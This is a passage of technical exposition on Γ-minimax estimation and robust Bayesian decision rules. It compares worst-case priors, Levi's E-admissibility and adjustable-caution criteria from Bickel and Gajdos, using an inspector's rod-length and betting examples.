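The Γ-minimax estimator is usually the Bayes estimator for the least favourable prior, so a Bayesian may ask why the statistician doesn't adopt that prior and drop the set of priors.

The reply, from Lim and Park, is that the worst prior is not a belief, because it changes with the loss and the sample size. When half the rods are long on average and lots may vary widely, the worst prior is uniform for a sample of four and Beta(5, 5) for a sample of 100. The uniform prior gives a 20% probability that a lot's share of long rods is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the Beta(5, 5) prior gives 47%. An inspector who plans a sample of four and finds that all four rods are long estimates the share at 0.83. Someone who held the Beta(5, 5) prior as a belief and stopped after the same four rods would estimate 0.64.

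A Bayesian can also use this example against Γ-minimax. If planning a larger sample shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about a given lot, it is odd that the plan changes how far four long rods move the estimate. A Γ-minimax statistician has to accept that the estimate depends on the whole planned experiment, as minimax estimates do.

The objection has more force when the least favourable prior stays the same however many readings the inspector takes. If Γ contains every prior with a known mean and variance, for example, the least favourable prior is always normal. Even then, adopting it as a belief goes too far, because the inspector would also use it for other purposes. The normal prior is the worst case for estimates under squared error, but Armstrong and colleagues showed that it is not the worst case for intervals.

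### Choices that are best under no prior

Some people who accept sets of priors still reject the worst-case rule. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld, the philosopher Isaac Levi and colleagues, compares it with E-admissibility, a rule Levi had proposed. E-admissibility allows an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set.

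A small change to the numbers in their example shows the conflict. The probability p of an event E lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Bet A pays 1 if E happens, bet B pays 1 if it doesn't, and bet C pays 0.4 for certain.

| Option | Expected payoff, p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

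If only the three bets are on offer, someone who follows the worst-case rule takes C. But for every p, at least one of A and B has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more, so no value of p makes C the best bet. Levi's rule allows A and B and excludes C.

The conflict disappears if the person can toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. The coin toss pays 0.5 on average whatever p is, so it becomes the worst-case choice, and it is also a best choice at p = 0.5. More generally, the conflict disappears when the options include all their mixtures and the set of probabilities is closed and convex. Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem of Peter Walley's that, under these conditions, any option that no other beats under every probability in the set is best under at least one of them. The worst-case choice is such an option, because if another option beat it under every probability in a closed set,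 that option would have a better worst case.

Under squared error, the inspector can average the two guesses instead of tossing a coin and do at least as well. When a saddle point exists, the Γ-minimax estimator is best under the least favourable prior, which belongs to Γ, so the estimator meets Levi's demand. The objection still applies if Γ is not convex, or if the statistician picks from a short list of estimators, as a laboratory with a few approved methods might. The Γ-minimax estimator for the two machines is best under an equal mixture of the two priors, but not under either prior alone. Schervish and colleagues note that it is controversial whether a set of probabilities has to include such mixtures. Including them seems reasonable in the workshop, since the inspector has no idea how many rods come from each machine.

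The person may not stick with the result of the coin toss. If it comes up A, the person holds a bet with a worst case of 0.3 and would switch to C if it were still on offer. Anyone who foresees the switch knows that the plan to toss the coin will yield 0.4 rather than 0.5. Schervish and colleagues trace such sequential incoherence to the failure of independence. Levi's rule satisfies independence in the sense that a mixture of two excluded options is also excluded. Averaging the guesses avoids this switch because there is no toss to react to, but the statistician may still want to change the estimate after seeing the data.

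None of this exposes the worst-case rule to a sure loss, the standard objection to departing from Bayesian reasoning. Schervish and colleagues prove that no finite collection of bets can lose money in every state if the rule ranks each bet above not betting. If the collection did lose in every state, its total expected value would be negative under any probability in the set. At least one of the bets would then have a negative expected value too, and someone following the rule would have rejected it.

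Levi's rule also leaves more undecided. In the example with a variance between 0 and 3, every multiple of the reading from 0 to 0.75x is best under some prior in the set. The inspector needs one number, so choosing among these estimates requires a further test. Levi adds tests for this, such as comparing how secure the options are. If security means worst-case Bayes risk and a saddle point exists, this two-step procedure gives the Γ-minimax estimator.

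### When the set may be wrong

Minimax statisticians object that the guarantee can fail if Γ leaves out the true prior. In the problem of the four rods, a set that was too small made the risk up to six times the guaranteed value. Bickel (2012), in *Controlling the degree of caution in statistical inference*, quotes Bradley Efron's view that the disagreement is about attitudes to science. Bayesians use all their information to make quick progress, while frequentists want conclusions that survive hostile scrutiny, so they try to "do well, or at least not too badly" against any prior. A reader who doesn't accept the inspector's records has no reason to trust an estimate that relies on them.

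The minimax estimator's guarantee also depends on an assumption, the model for the data. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) allows for errors in that model by pairing it with every possible prior and then adding all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler radius. The best decisions are then the minimax decisions for an exponentially tilted loss, which gives disproportionate weight to large errors.

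Several authors answer the objection by making the amount of caution adjustable. Gajdos and colleagues separate the information, a set of probabilities, from the person's attitude to its vagueness. Under their axioms, the value of an option is ε times its worst expected utility over the set plus 1 − ε times its expected utility at the centre of the set. In the betting example the centre is p = 0.5, so A and B are each worth 0.5 − 0.2ε, and C is worth 0.4. A person takes C only if ε is above one half, so a less cautious person avoids the conflict with Levi's rule even without a coin.

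The same formula works for estimators. If the set contains every prior and π₀ replaces the centre, the criterion is the same as for the contamination class, and ε is the share of rods that can be anything.

After the data are observed, Bickel gives weight κ to the worst posterior expected loss and weight 1 − κ to the expected loss under one working posterior. A κ of 0 gives the Bayes estimate and a κ of 1 gives the conditional Γ-minimax estimate. Suppose the two machines are the only possibilities, the reading is 2, and the working prior is the one for the long-cutting machine. The estimate is then 1.5 − κ for κ up to one half, and 1 for any larger κ.

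Bickel gives two reasons for not stopping there. First, if nothing limits θ, the worst loss is infinite for every guess, so the criterion does not distinguish between them for any κ above 0. Second, full caution may not lead to a standard frequentist procedure. Bickel's alternative uses a confidence distribution, which gives each confidence interval a probability equal to its confidence level. For the gauge, this distribution is normal with mean x and variance 1. The statistician uses the mixture closest to the confidence distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all mixtures that give weight 1 − κ to the working posterior and κ to some posterior in the set.

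For example, suppose the working posterior gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.4, the lowest plausible probability is 0.2, and the p-value is 0.03. The method gives 0.4 with no caution, 0.3 with κ = 0.5, and 0.2 with full caution. The plausible range keeps the answer well above the p-value.

For a normal mean with no restriction on the prior, Bickel concludes that any κ above 0 gives the reading itself as the estimate. This seems to be a mistake, because the confidence distribution is one of the allowed mixtures only if its density is everywhere at least 1 − κ times that of the working posterior. With a normal working prior of variance 1 and a reading of 2, κ must be at least 0.74 to meet this condition. At κ = 0.5, the estimate is about 1.81, between the Bayes estimate of 1 and the reading. The corrected method is more useful than the published one because its estimate moves gradually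 from the Bayes estimate to the reading as κ increases.

Bickel (2017), in *Departing from Bayesian inference toward minimaxity*, offers a simpler adjustment that needs no set of priors. The statistician raises the loss to a power Δ before averaging it over the posterior. Setting Δ = 1 gives the Bayes action, and as Δ grows the action approaches the minimax one. Bickel suggests Δ = 2 as a default. For example, if a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 5%, the estimate of whether it is true under squared error loss rises to 27% at Δ = 2 and approaches 50% as Δ grows. For any fixed Δ, the effect fades as the data accumulate.

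For the gauge, however, this adjustment does not change the estimate. The posterior under a normal prior is symmetric around x/2, so x/2 minimises the average of every power of the squared error. An inspector whose prior is far too narrow would get the same estimate with Δ = 2 as without the adjustment.
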